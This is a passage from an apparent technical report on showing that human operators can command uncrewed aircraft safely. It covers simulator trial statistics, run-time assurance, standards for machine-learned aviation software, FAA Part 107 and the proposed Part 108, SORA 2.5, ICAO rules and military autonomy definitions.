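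A good trial also records how operators spent their time. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten certified drone pilots to supervise four simulated aircraft over a wildfire. Each pilot completed four trials of about 15 minutes. In two of them, a software assistant reported changes in risk and recommended a response, such as landing every aircraft. The scenarios involved either a battery draining too quickly or weather that affected all four aircraft.

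The researchers timed how long pilots took to open a possible response and then how long they took to carry it out. If an operator of the delivery aircraft took 25 seconds to order a hold, similar timings would show whether the alert was hard to notice or the command was hard to give.

Dulchinos and colleagues found that the assistant made no significant difference to performance, workload, situation awareness or trust, but ten pilots are too few to detect a modest effect. The researchers called the study exploratory and used it mainly to try out their measures. A manufacturer needs early studies like this to improve a design, then a larger trial of the final version. If the manufacturer changes the hold button after that trial, it has to justify still relying on the results.

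### What sixty successful trials prove

Suppose 60 operators each face one unexpected route change in the simulator, and all 60 stop the aircraft in time. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If an operator fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the 95% upper bound, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

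For 60 trials without a failure, p is 4.9%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, 60 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately p.

| Independent trials | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one trial fails. Few manufacturers could afford to run either number of trials.

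A trial can also lead to the rejection of an acceptable system. If operators' true failure rate is 1%, about 45% of 60-person trials will include at least one failure. A manufacturer that reruns the trial until no operator fails will eventually pass without improving anything, so the regulator needs to see every attempt.

### Why one crew cannot supply all the trials

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that, for a given failure rate, the result of one trial doesn't change the probability of failure in another. Repeated trials by the same operator are not independent. For example, one operator in ten might misread the symbol for a new route and always fail, while everyone else always succeeds. If a single operator does all 60 trials, the chance of a perfect score is 90%. With 60 different operators, it falls to about 0.2%.

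Crew members also learn from the first route change what the test is about, so they will respond faster to the next one. Even different crews may have learned the same mistake from a shared instructor.

The wildfire study had 40 trials but only ten pilots. A manufacturer that used the same arrangement and saw no failures could put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 7% if all 40 trials were independent. If each pilot always performed the same way, there would be only ten independent results, and the bound would be about 26%. The truth would probably lie in between, but without any failures the manufacturer could not tell where. Adding pilots is usually more useful than adding trials for each one.

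### Sampling rare events

If an unintended route change happens once in 10,000 flights, a manufacturer would need about 600,000 flights to observe 60 such changes. Testers therefore create the event in a simulator to estimate how often operators fail to correct it, and they estimate separately how often it happens. The manufacturer needs evidence for both estimates. With one route change per 10,000 flights, if operators fail to correct 5% of the changes, the aircraft would leave its area about once in 200,000 flights.

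Testers can also run more trials in the conditions where failure is most likely, then adjust for how often those conditions occur. Suppose one route change in ten happens while the operator is handling another alarm. The testers see 6 failures in 200 trials with the other alarm, or 3%, and none in 100 trials without it. The failure rate across all 300 trials is 2%, but the estimate for real flights is only 0.3%, because the 3% rate applies to just a tenth of route changes.

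That lower figure is uncertain because the 100 easy trials rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and most real events occur under the easy condition. The adjustment also depends on knowing how often the other alarm occurs.

Surprise is harder to reproduce than workload, because people in a simulator expect something to happen. Testers can put the route change late in a long, otherwise ordinary session and test each person with only one, which makes each result more expensive but also more useful.

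### Flight tests and service records

Flight tests check whether the simulator was realistic. They measure the real link delay and the aircraft's stopping distance, and show whether the operator can hear the alert in a working control room. The manufacturer can test the whole sequence safely by flying over empty land and setting a mock boundary well inside the real one. A few dozen flights are too few to establish a low failure rate, but they can reveal, for example, that the aircraft takes 6 seconds to stop instead of the 4 seconds simulated.

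Controlled tests can also miss important failures. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) analysed flight tests of an autonomous helicopter system that selected landing sites. The system could do this under controlled conditions, but could not do it in situations that its designers had not anticipated and where a pilot would use judgement. The equivalent for the delivery aircraft would be a route change during an event that none of the test scenarios included.

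After the aircraft enters service, the manufacturer can check its assumptions against real flights. ARP4761A leaves this work to two companion documents, ARP5150A and ARP5151A. For large aeroplanes, EASA expects the companies that hold design approvals to analyse incidents involving human intervention, looking for crew behaviour that differs from what they assumed during certification, and to assess its effect on safety.

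The delivery company would need to record every unintended route change, the operator's response time and the aircraft's ground speed, even when the flight ended safely. For example, an operator who stopped the aircraft in 19 seconds would have prevented an accident but used almost all of the time allowed.

Post, Woods and IJtsma argue in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that wrong assumptions about how people interact with advanced technology often lead to breakdowns. The safety case from the design stage may then be inadequate, and the system may need changes. For example, if the records showed frequent ground speeds above 20 metres per second, the company would have to fly farther from the edge or stop flying in strong winds.

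### The assurance case on one page

The claim applies to one trained operator supervising one aircraft, with a working link and a ground speed of no more than 20 metres per second.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer has identified how the route could change unintentionally | Functional hazard assessment and STPA | The analysts have not missed an important cause |
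| The station alerts the operator within 2 seconds | Software tests and link measurements | The reported position is true |
| The operator orders a hold within 20 seconds | Task analysis and 60 simulator trials without a failure | Real operators resemble the participants and cope equally well with surprise |
| The aircraft receives the command and stops within 5 seconds | Flight tests | The aircraft is healthy and within its speed limit |
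| The other claims remain true in service | Incident records and a review of every design change | Staff report events that ended safely |

The numerical evidence is weakest for the operator's response. Sixty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%, so "can stop" may mean "stops at least 19 times in 20". Whether that is good enough depends on how often the route changes and what lies beyond the edge. A regulator might accept that rate if the aircraft would stray over farmland but reject it beside an airport.

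The table also shows two cases that the claim does not cover. The operator cannot stop the aircraft if the link has failed, and may never try to if the reported position is false. The manufacturer needs some other protection in both cases.

### Run-time assurance

A monitor on board the aircraft could provide part of that protection. ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard, describes how to build such a safeguard, called run-time assurance, around a function too complex to test fully. The complex function controls the aircraft while a simpler monitor checks throughout the flight that the aircraft stays within set limits. If the aircraft is about to break a limit, a switch transfers control to a trusted backup.

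On the delivery aircraft, the complex function is the software that plans detours. The monitor measures the distance to the edge of the approved area, and the backup stops the aircraft and holds it in place. The manufacturer can concentrate its most rigorous work on the monitor, the switch and the backup, which together may be far simpler than the planning software.

The switching rule has to leave the aircraft enough room to stop. Suppose the monitor triggers the switch 100 metres from the edge, and switching takes 1 second. At 20 metres per second, the aircraft travels 20 metres before it starts to brake and another 40 while braking, so it stops 40 metres short of the edge. If a tailwind raises its speed to 30 metres per second, it travels 30 metres and then 90, and stops 20 metres past the edge. The monitor, switch and backup would all have worked as designed, but the 100-metre limit would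 have been too short for that speed. A better rule would increase the distance with speed.

The limit can also be wrong because someone loaded an old map of the approved area. If the monitor uses the same position report as the planner, a false position will make both fail and mislead the operator too. The manufacturer therefore cannot multiply a 5% chance of operator failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance of monitor failure and claim a risk of 1 in 20,000, because that calculation holds only if the failures are independent.

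The backup needs to be safe in the circumstances where it takes over. Holding in place suits an aircraft with ten minutes of battery left, but not one with thirty seconds. The designers also need a rule for when to return control to the planner. If the monitor returns it as soon as the aircraft is within limits, the faulty planner may steer toward those limits again, and control could switch back and forth.

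When the monitor acts, the station should show the operator which limit triggered it, what the backup is doing, how long the backup can continue and which commands still work. An operator who sees the aircraft stop for no apparent reason may assume that the planner has failed to move it and order the aircraft to continue. In this example, the safest arrangement is for the aircraft to hold until the operator has chosen a valid route, and to land automatically if the battery runs low first.

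With run-time assurance, a manufacturer may be able to show that the aircraft usually stays inside its area even if the operator does nothing. This is valuable for safety, but it does not show that the operator can intervene.

### Functions learned from data

The planner might use machine learning to recognise bad weather and choose a detour. Conventional assurance relies on tracing each piece of software back to a requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from training data, and engineers cannot identify which of its numbers implement a particular requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* identifies the same difficulty with systems that gain their abilities by learning instead of design.

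SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a joint standard to fill this gap, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The draft applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems. Its first edition covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It can be used up to development assurance level C, the middle of five levels, so developers could not use it for a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

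The draft drew about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target date of 31 December 2026 and still lists it as a draft.

The first edition of ED-324 also leaves out human factors. Once it is published, a manufacturer could follow it carefully and produce good evidence about the planner, but none about whether an operator would notice a bad detour. A separate EUROCAE report on human factors, ER-43, is a draft with the same target date as ED-324.

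EASA's work on trustworthy AI gives the human role more attention, sorting AI into levels partly by what people do. At level 1, the AI assists a person. At level 2, it cooperates with people and may act automatically while they oversee it. At level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention as events unfold. A planner that proposes detours for the operator's approval would probably be at level 1, and one that adopts them under supervision at level 2.

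In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed AI specifications for aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), they cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. The agency plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. It lists manufacturers of uncrewed aircraft among those the work will affect.

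Level 3 is at an earlier stage. EASA (2026) addressed it in a draft concept paper that was open for comment until 12 August. The paper considers operations in which the person is remote or absent. It is technical guidance still under development and is not binding.

The US Department of Defense (2025) warns in its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems that rapid changes make it hard to generalise from particular tests. If the delivery company retrains its planner every month, the new version may choose detours that look different on the map, and the 60 simulator trials would show only how operators responded to the old version. The company would have to either repeat some of the trials or show that the change does not affect the operator's task.

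### NASA's research on new human roles

Most of these methods were developed for aircraft with a pilot in the cockpit. From 2021 to 2024, NASA funded three teams to study how to assure aircraft in which people have less traditional roles. Neogi and colleagues bring the results together.

A team at Pennsylvania State University examined whether someone would notice a fault in time. The researchers simulated a day of 60 delivery flights by five small aircraft, one of which had a worn battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to complete a flight. They varied how the simulated team members shared work and information, and when those members checked on one another.

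No arrangement detected the battery fault perfectly. Accuracy depended on who had the relevant information and when the check took place. Busy team members postponed checks until it was too late for them to be useful. In practice, missed checks can go unnoticed because they usually have no consequences when everything is going well. Airlines make cross-checks an explicit part of crew procedures for this reason, and the researchers suggest that new operations may need something similar. The team members were computer models, so the simulation does not predict how often real operators would miss the fault.

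Other researchers studied hazards that the analysis might miss. Researchers at Iowa State University pointed out that automated safety checks on a design model cannot be trusted if the model omits the dangerous scenario, and they extended STPA to look for such omissions. Researchers at MIT adapted STPA to teams in which authority can overlap, move between members or be held by no one. If two operators share responsibility for the delivery aircraft, each may expect the other to order the hold. An analysis that considers one operator at a time could easily miss this.

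The MIT team also examined 101 interactions between people or machines that share control in aerospace systems. Systems not yet in service tended to share control in more complicated ways than those already in use. The sample came mostly from research papers and may not be representative, but it suggests that safety methods will have to deal with more of these interactions.

A team led by Collins Aerospace used mathematical proof to check designs for an autonomous co-pilot working with a human pilot. Keeping the roles, requirements and assumptions in one model helped the team find assumptions that contradicted each other. Such a proof covers the human only as the model describes them. For example, if the model assumes the operator always responds within 20 seconds, the proof cannot show that real operators do.

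The Collins team also tested software that learned when a pilot wanted an alert about a sensor error. In 50 trials with scripted pilot responses, the learned preferences settled after about 35. False alarms fell when the software could learn separate preferences for different phases of flight. But the final thresholds depended partly on the starting values, and Neogi and colleagues call the choice of when to stop training "more an art than a science". Alerts that differ between operators would also complicate the delivery company's trials, because the operators would no longer all be testing the same display.

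Researchers know more about how people fail than about how they keep flights safe. Neogi and colleagues cite an FAA working group's study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. An assurance case built from known failures and planned responses cannot fully account for how operators handle such unplanned events. A manufacturer that reduces the operator's role may therefore remove a safeguard that its analysis did not include.

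Neogi and colleagues therefore recommend introducing new roles in stages, starting with work such as firefighting and hurricane relief, where the people exposed to the unknown risks also stand to benefit substantially. They want operators and manufacturers to plan data collection from the start, so that the data can reveal a problem before it causes an accident or even a near miss.

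## What civil aviation regulators require

Civil regulators differ over whose competence a manufacturer or operating organisation must prove. Some require a licensed pilot for each flight, some rely more on the aircraft and the company that flies it, and some require more evidence for riskier flights.

| | US Part 107 (in force) | US Part 108 (proposed) | European Union, using SORA 2.5 | ICAO, for international flights |
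|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in command? | A certificated remote pilot | A supervisor appointed by the operating organisation | A remote pilot who can intervene | A licensed remote pilot |
| What must the interface do? | Let the pilot direct the aircraft | Accept simple commands, with no flying by hand | Be clear and not cause confusion, fatigue or errors | Meet airworthiness requirements along with the aircraft |
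| What evidence is needed? | Checks before flight, and a safety justification for any waiver | A declaration that the aircraft meets accepted standards | A human factors evaluation, stricter for riskier flights | A pilot's licence and certificates for the aircraft and the organisation |
| Who checks it? | The pilot, or the FAA for a waiver | The manufacturer, the operating organisation and the FAA | The applicant, the national authority and sometimes EASA | National authorities |

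The European Union requires a risk assessment by law, but SORA is only one accepted way to do it.

### Part 107 and its waivers

Part 107 covers drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg). A remote pilot qualifies by passing a knowledge test, with no test of flying skill. No one may act as pilot in command, handle the controls, or serve as visual observer for more than one aircraft at a time.

There are no design rules for the control station. Before each flight, the pilot must check that the aircraft is in a safe condition and that its control link works. In flight, the pilot in command must be able to direct the aircraft well enough to comply with the operating rules. A control app with a confusing map is therefore legal as long as the pilot can still direct the aircraft that well.

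An applicant who wants one pilot to fly several aircraft describes the operation to the FAA and explains why it would be safe. If the FAA agrees, it grants a waiver with conditions. Drone light shows are a common use of these waivers. One pilot may command hundreds of drones, but they follow programmed choreography over ground that the organisers keep clear, so a single command to the whole group can end the flight safely. A good record at light shows is therefore little help to a company that wants one pilot to supervise ten deliveries over houses, where each aircraft may need a different response.

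The FAA requires a separate waiver for flying beyond the pilot's sight. Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, gives the example of a pipeline operator that has to manage 20 such waivers. The FAA does not grant them for carrying other people's goods for payment, so delivery companies usually operate under Part 135, the rules for small commercial air carriers, with exemptions from requirements that assume a pilot on board.

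### The Part 108 proposal

The FAA proposed Part 108 in August 2025 to replace this system of individual permissions for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Congress had required a final rule within 16 months of the proposal, but that deadline passed on 7 December 2026 without one, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The next morning the text was still with the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which had been reviewing it since 10 July. The final rule may differ from the proposal on any of the points below.

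According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) would stay at or below 400 feet, start from sites with controlled access and take place in areas the agency had approved. Some of the aircraft could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg).

The word "pilot" largely disappears from the proposed roles. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls this a corporate responsibility model, in which the operating organisation, more than any individual, is responsible for safety and compliance. The organisation would appoint an operations supervisor, who would have final authority over the safe and secure operation of all its aircraft but would not normally direct individual flights. The supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise, and the organisation would judge whether they had enough.

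That job would go to a flight coordinator, who watches the aircraft and can intervene. A coordinator would need at least five hours' experience with the make and model of aircraft in the past 12 months, supervised by a qualified person. Neither role would require an FAA certificate or an aviation medical examination. Both would require security vetting, and staff could work no more than 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week.

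The supervisor would therefore have command authority, but the coordinator would have the map and controls needed to exercise it. If a storm threatened seven delivery aircraft, a coordinator who had to telephone the supervisor, perhaps in another city, for permission could easily use up the time available for landing them. The organisation's procedures would have to specify what the coordinator could do without asking.

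Some flights might have no coordinator. According to DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, the proposal requires one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for it. If the FAA accepted an aircraft whose instructions did not, that aircraft could fly with no one watching. The supervisor would still have final authority over the flight, but would have to exercise it beforehand, by approving the route and the aircraft's responses to trouble.

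### What simplified user interaction allows

Part 108 would require "simplified user interaction", which would limit how a coordinator can control an aircraft. The FAA's explanation of the proposal, quoted by DroneXL, rules out "pilot-in-the-loop designs that rely on manual control". The forbidden devices would include pedals, sticks, yokes, throttles and the joystick controllers that hobbyists use. Buttons, knobs and touchscreens would be acceptable, but only for simple commands such as changing speed, height or heading.

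Of the three nested control loops, the coordinator could act on the navigation and mission loops, while only the aircraft would control its attitude. If a crane had gone up on a delivery route since the last survey, for example, the coordinator could order the aircraft to hold, climb 100 feet or turn left, but could not steer it around the crane by hand. According to Pilot Institute, the aircraft would have to remain stable in normal and abnormal conditions, including bad weather and equipment failures.

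This design prevents some of the accidents described earlier. The external pilots of the Hunter and Pioneer could not have confused left and right if they had landed the aircraft by pressing a button marked "land". But a touchscreen can be as confusing as a joystick. If a coordinator selects the wrong aircraft on a crowded map and presses "land", that still legally counts as correct use of simplified user interaction.

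### Who decides the number of aircraft

Part 108 would set no general limit on how many aircraft one coordinator could supervise. The manufacturer would state a ratio of aircraft to coordinators in its operating instructions. The organisation would have its own duty not to assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person could safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions (Nilsson, 2025, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*).

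The two requirements would set separate limits. If the manufacturer stated a ratio of ten to one, an organisation could not assign ten aircraft on that basis alone on an afternoon when storms could make all of them need help at once, and might have to assign four. The duty to consider emergencies is a strength of the proposal, because fan-out estimates based on average workload omit them.

However, the manufacturer would need good evidence for its ratio of aircraft to coordinators, and it has a commercial reason to prefer a high one. A drone that needs one coordinator for every 20 aircraft is cheaper to run than one that needs a coordinator for every five. The buyer may have no simulator in which to check the claim.

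The proposal also limits fleet size. For lower-risk work, an organisation could apply for a two-year permit, which for package delivery would cover up to 100 aircraft of no more than 55 pounds each. The permit would not entitle one coordinator to supervise all 100. Larger fleets and flights over more crowded areas would need an operating certificate, with closer FAA oversight and a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding and controlling risks.

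### Acceptance through industry standards

The FAA normally certifies an aircraft design after examining it in detail. Under Part 108 it would instead grant "airworthiness acceptance", much as it already does for remote identification equipment. It would first accept a standard as a means of compliance. The manufacturer would then test its design against that standard and declare that it complies.

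The manufacturer would also have to inspect and test each aircraft it built, keep flight data for at least two years and give the FAA access to its facilities and records. In FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford presented this as an improvement on "a little bit of the Wild West". He planned to regulate to a common standard, make sure aircraft comply and then keep monitoring them.

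For human command, the value of a manufacturer's declaration of compliance would depend heavily on the standard used. A standard could require only that a hold command always be visible, or it could require trials in which ordinary coordinators have to notice a fault and order a hold in time. A manufacturer could truthfully declare compliance with either, but only the trials would produce evidence of how people perform. ASTM's draft standard for the human factors of control stations is an obvious candidate for use in such declarations once it is finished.

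### The dispute over pilots and manual control

The FAA argues that different aircraft call for different safeguards. Pilots fly many Part 107 drones largely by hand, and the FAA does not check the reliability of each design, so it tests the pilot's knowledge. Computers would fly the Part 108 aircraft, and the industry already relies on "technology rather than human interaction or intervention to ensure safe flight". A pilot's certificate would test people on work that the aircraft does, so the agency wants to check the technology and hold the company responsible.

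Coordinators do not fly the aircraft, which is a good reason not to test them on flying by hand, but they may still need some other examination. In a formal comment reported by DroneXL (2025), Pilot Institute compared them to airline dispatchers, who do not fly aircraft either but need an FAA certificate and 200 hours of training. It warned that without a common test, companies could get by with minimal training programmes. It asked for coordinators to hold a Part 107 certificate with an extra rating for autonomous flights beyond visual line of sight.

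Other critics also want certified people, but disagree about the certificate. In *Part 108* (2025), Drone U, another training company, proposes the existing Part 107 certificate as a minimum. It opposes a new certificate and says each organisation should teach the additional skills. DroneUp, a drone company, opposes removing the remote pilot. If the FAA goes ahead, DroneUp wants at least a more demanding training requirement and a title that better reflects the job, "Remote Operational Control Specialist".

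The ban on flying by hand drew separate objections. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) summarises the complaint that the ban would remove human intervention as a backstop and ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots. Aloft, which makes software for drone operators, told the FAA that most current flights beyond visual line of sight combine automation with human control and have operated safely under thousands of waivers. Drone U argued that an aircraft without a manual override is more likely to crash when its systems are degraded.

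Whether an override helps depends on what has failed. If the aircraft has lost satellite positioning but still has a good video link, a skilled pilot may be able to land it safely by eye, whereas an automatic "return home" function has no reliable position data to follow. The drones in the FleetScape study that lost positioning needed this kind of manual help. If the link itself has failed, neither a joystick nor a touchscreen will help. With a delay of a second or two, correcting the aircraft's attitude by hand can make its motion worse, because each correction responds to motion that has already changed.

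A good safety record under waivers is relevant but limited evidence about the contribution of manual control, because the record also depends on the pilots' skill, the choice of easy routes and the conditions the FAA imposed. Measuring that contribution would require counting how often pilots took over, how often this prevented a crash and how often it caused one.

A compromise published by DroneXL (2025) would keep most of Part 108 and add another option for low-risk flights. A certificated remote pilot would be responsible for each such flight, either flying with a standard controller or supervising a simple programmed route, as in mapping. This would suit a contractor inspecting one power line at a time. It would not settle whether a coordinator supervising ten highly automated aircraft should have a joystick, which would be useful for only one aircraft at a time.

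### A test with three pilots and three non-pilots

A small FAA-sponsored test offers some support for simplified controls. Three licensed pilots flew a set profile that included system failures, using one level of automation. Three people with no flying experience then flew the same profile using a higher level called EZ-Fly. In EZ-Fly, the hand control sets the aircraft's direction of travel, and software works out the attitude needed. The display is built around the flight path, and the software handles system failures itself. The non-pilots flew more safely and precisely than the pilots.

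The result shows that good automation can make up for a lack of training on a particular task. It is much weaker evidence about who should supervise delivery drones. With three people in each group, even a result in which every non-pilot beat every pilot would happen by chance one time in 20. The test also changed both the person and the automation, so the pilots might have done better still if they had used EZ-Fly too.

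The test included only failures that EZ-Fly could handle, so it does not show what non-pilots would do when the automation was wrong or could not handle a failure. Each person was also actively flying one aircraft, so the test did not cover long, quiet periods of supervision, when operators tend to miss things. EZ-Fly kept a hand control for steering, which is closer to what the critics of Part 108 want than to the buttons and touchscreens the FAA proposes.

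### Aircraft that the coordinator cannot see

Groups representing pilots of crewed aircraft, including the airline pilots' union and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), object to lighter training and oversight for drone staff, Daleo reports in *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*. But much of their criticism concerns a change to the right of way.

Drones currently give way to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposed Part 108, a low-flying crewed aircraft that did not broadcast its position electronically would in some places have to give way to a drone operating under the rule. The exceptions Ryan lists include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, busy controlled airspace and the most densely populated areas. DLA Piper reports a complaint that the proposal would create a one-way gap in visibility, because the drones could not broadcast on the system that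 crewed aircraft use to see one another.

Detection rules affect human command because a coordinator can respond only to traffic that appears on the display. Part 108 would require equipment that detects aircraft not broadcasting their position, but only over the most crowded areas. Elsewhere, a crop-spraying aeroplane without a transmitter might never appear on the screen, so the coordinator would have no reason to intervene. The aeroplane's pilot would have to give way to a small drone that is very hard to see from a moving cockpit. AOPA wants drones to be able to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast.

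The FAA (2025) proposal had received 1,025,014 comments by late January 2026. That month the FAA reopened the comment period for the right-of-way rules and the electronic equipment they depend on, but not for the roles of the supervisor and coordinator. The US Government Accountability Office later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. AOPA has asked for a supplementary proposal before any final rule, while Ryan quotes the drone industry's main association urging the government to publish without further delay.

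### SORA 2.5 in Europe

European law retains the role of remote pilot and defines it broadly enough to cover automated flight. A remote pilot either works the controls or monitors the aircraft's course while "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time". The definition allows a pilot to use a joystick, a touchscreen or both. A flight in which the pilot cannot intervene counts as autonomous.

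The European Union sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. Those in the "open" category need no authorisation. Those in the "certified" category, such as flights carrying passengers, face requirements like those for crewed aviation. Most flights beyond visual line of sight fall in the "specific" category between these two, where the operating organisation must usually submit a risk assessment to its national aviation authority.

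The Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, is the usual method. JARUS, a group of experts from aviation authorities around the world, published version 2.5 in 2024, and EASA adopted it in 2025 as an acceptable means of compliance. An organisation may propose another method, but must show that it is as good.

The applicant first works out a ground risk class from the aircraft's size and speed and the number of people underneath. Safety measures, such as a parachute, can lower this class. The applicant then assigns an air risk class, from a to d, based on the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. A table combines the two classes into a level from I to VI, called the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level). The SAIL determines how much evidence the applicant needs for each safety objective.

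Suppose a medicine-delivery drone is less than a metre across and flies at no more than 25 metres per second. It serves a village and a nearby town, both in uncontrolled airspace:

| | Village | Town |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 50 to 500 | 500 to 5,000 |
| Initial ground risk class | 4 | 5 |
| Reduction for a parachute | None fitted | 1 |
| Final ground risk class | 4 | 4 |
| Air risk class | b | c |
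| SAIL | III | IV |
| Evidence needed about the interface | Low | Medium |

The parachute makes up for the larger number of people in the town, but the SAIL is still higher there because SORA assumes that crewed aircraft, such as helicopters, are more common at low level over towns. The same drone and control station therefore need stronger evidence for the town than for the village.

### The human factors objective

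One of SORA's objectives, number 20, calls for a human factors evaluation showing that the interface is appropriate for the mission. The interface has to present information and controls clearly and briefly. It must not confuse the crew, tire them unreasonably or contribute to errors that could affect safety. This requirement is the same at every level. What changes is the proof:

| Robustness | Required at | How the applicant evaluates the interface | Outside check of the evaluation |
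|---|---|---|---|
| None | SAIL I | No evaluation required | None |
| Low | SAIL II and III | Inspection or analysis | None required |
| Medium | SAIL IV and V | Demonstration or simulation | The authority reviews the evidence |
| High | SAIL VI | Demonstration or simulation | A competent third party, in Europe normally EASA, watches the evaluation |

At low robustness, a specialist could review the screens with a checklist. At Nogales, that might have been enough to find the lever with two functions, since anyone comparing the two consoles could have noticed it. The specialist would probably have needed a simulation to discover that a hurried crew would mistake the engine alarm for a lost satellite link, and SORA requires simulation only from SAIL IV. An applicant who uses a simulator must also justify that it represents the real conditions.

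SORA explicitly requires an evaluation of the operator interface, whereas Part 107 has no equivalent. But SORA's objective does not state how many people must take part, how well they must perform or which failures they must face. One applicant could run 60 trials with 60 operators and a surprise fault in each, while another could have two experienced pilots demonstrate a normal delivery. Both would have offered a demonstration or simulation, and the authority would have to judge whether the second was adequate.

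The amount of evidence required also depends more on the danger to other people than on the difficulty of the operator's job. One pilot supervising ten drones over farmland might need only an inspection of the interface, while one pilot supervising a single drone over a town would need a simulation, even though the ten-drone station is likely to be more confusing. An authority can address this by requiring the evaluation to cover the whole mission, including several aircraft in trouble at once, since the interface has to suit the mission. SORA sets no numerical ratio of aircraft to pilots.

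Other objectives aim to limit the effects of human error. One calls for automatic protection if the pilot's commands would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, and another for safe recovery after an error. There are also requirements for crew training and the control link. SORA separately requires containment, meaning that the aircraft must not stray into neighbouring areas where it could do more harm. Run-time assurance is one way to meet this requirement.

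Regulators also do more of the checking as the SAIL rises. For the village deliveries, the national authority might accept the manufacturer's declarations about the design. From SAIL IV, EASA generally examines the design, and at SAIL V and VI it requires a full certificate. The aircraft is judged separately from the operation, so a control station that EASA has examined may still be unsuitable for an organisation that gives each pilot twice as many aircraft as the manufacturer tested.

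### Remote pilots on international flights

Larger aircraft that cross borders come under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO. Article 8 forbids flying an aircraft without a pilot over another country's territory unless that country gives special authorisation. ICAO's standards are meant to give countries a common basis for authorising these flights. They cover remotely piloted aircraft, which ICAO distinguishes from autonomous aircraft that do not allow a pilot to intervene.

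Under ICAO's rules, the operating organisation appoints a remote pilot in command for each flight. Like an airliner captain, this person has final authority over the aircraft while in command and is responsible for following the rules of the air, whether or not they are handling the controls. They may depart from those rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary. ICAO keeps authority with an individual on duty, whereas the Part 108 proposal would give it to a supervisor responsible for a whole fleet. This difference would matter most in an emergency that leaves only seconds to decide.

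The remote pilot needs a licence, which requires knowledge and skill tests and a medical assessment. The operating organisation needs its own certificate, and the aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness. The authority has to consider the aircraft, control station and link together, because a fault in one can affect the others. ICAO's standards do not prescribe the layout of the controls, and a pilot can command the aircraft by entering waypoints.

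Suppose a company wants to fly a large survey aircraft from Morocco across Spain to France. The company needs authorisation from Morocco, where the flight begins, and from each country the aircraft enters. Its request must include the pilots' licences, the aircraft's performance and detect-and-avoid equipment, the procedure for a lost link, the number and location of the control stations, and how crews will hand over between them. Spanish authorities can then ask, before the flight, what the aircraft would do if its link failed over Seville and who would be in command.

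National authorities, not ICAO, certify the aircraft and license the pilot. ICAO audits how well these authorities carry out their duties. Countries may also depart from ICAO's standards, so a pilot or aircraft accepted in one country may need extra approval in another.

A drone accepted under Part 108 would not automatically fit this system. Its coordinator would have no pilot's licence, and the drone would have airworthiness acceptance instead of a certificate of airworthiness. A delivery company in Detroit could run a long domestic route under the proposed rule, but to fly about a kilometre across the river to Windsor, Canada, it would need Canadian authorisation and probably a remote pilot.

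## Human control of military uncrewed aircraft

Civil regulators try to keep uncrewed aircraft from harming anyone, but the crew of an armed aircraft may use its weapons on purpose, so operating one requires authority to use force as well as authority to fly. Authority to fly covers the route, height, speed and landing, while authority to use force covers what the aircraft may attack, when and with which weapon. Different people can hold the two, and a military can automate nearly all the flying while a person still makes the decision to attack.

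### One mission, two kinds of authority

In an invented example, rocket launchers on trucks have been firing at a town from a nearby valley, and an uncrewed aircraft patrols the valley to find them. It plans its own route, avoids other aircraft and keeps its camera on anything its software marks. When the software marks a truck as a launcher, the aircraft circles until the operator approves an attack on that truck. The operator is on the loop for the flight, which they only supervise, and in the loop for the attack, which needs their approval.

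Autonomous flight can affect the decision to attack. If the aircraft turns by itself to avoid a missile, its camera may no longer show the crossroads that the operator was checking for civilians. The control station has to show that the view has changed, and any approval to attack that depended on the earlier view should lapse.

The US military draws its main boundary at the choice of target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines three kinds of weapon system:

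- A semi-autonomous system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find and track them, rank them and even time the shot.
- An autonomous system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
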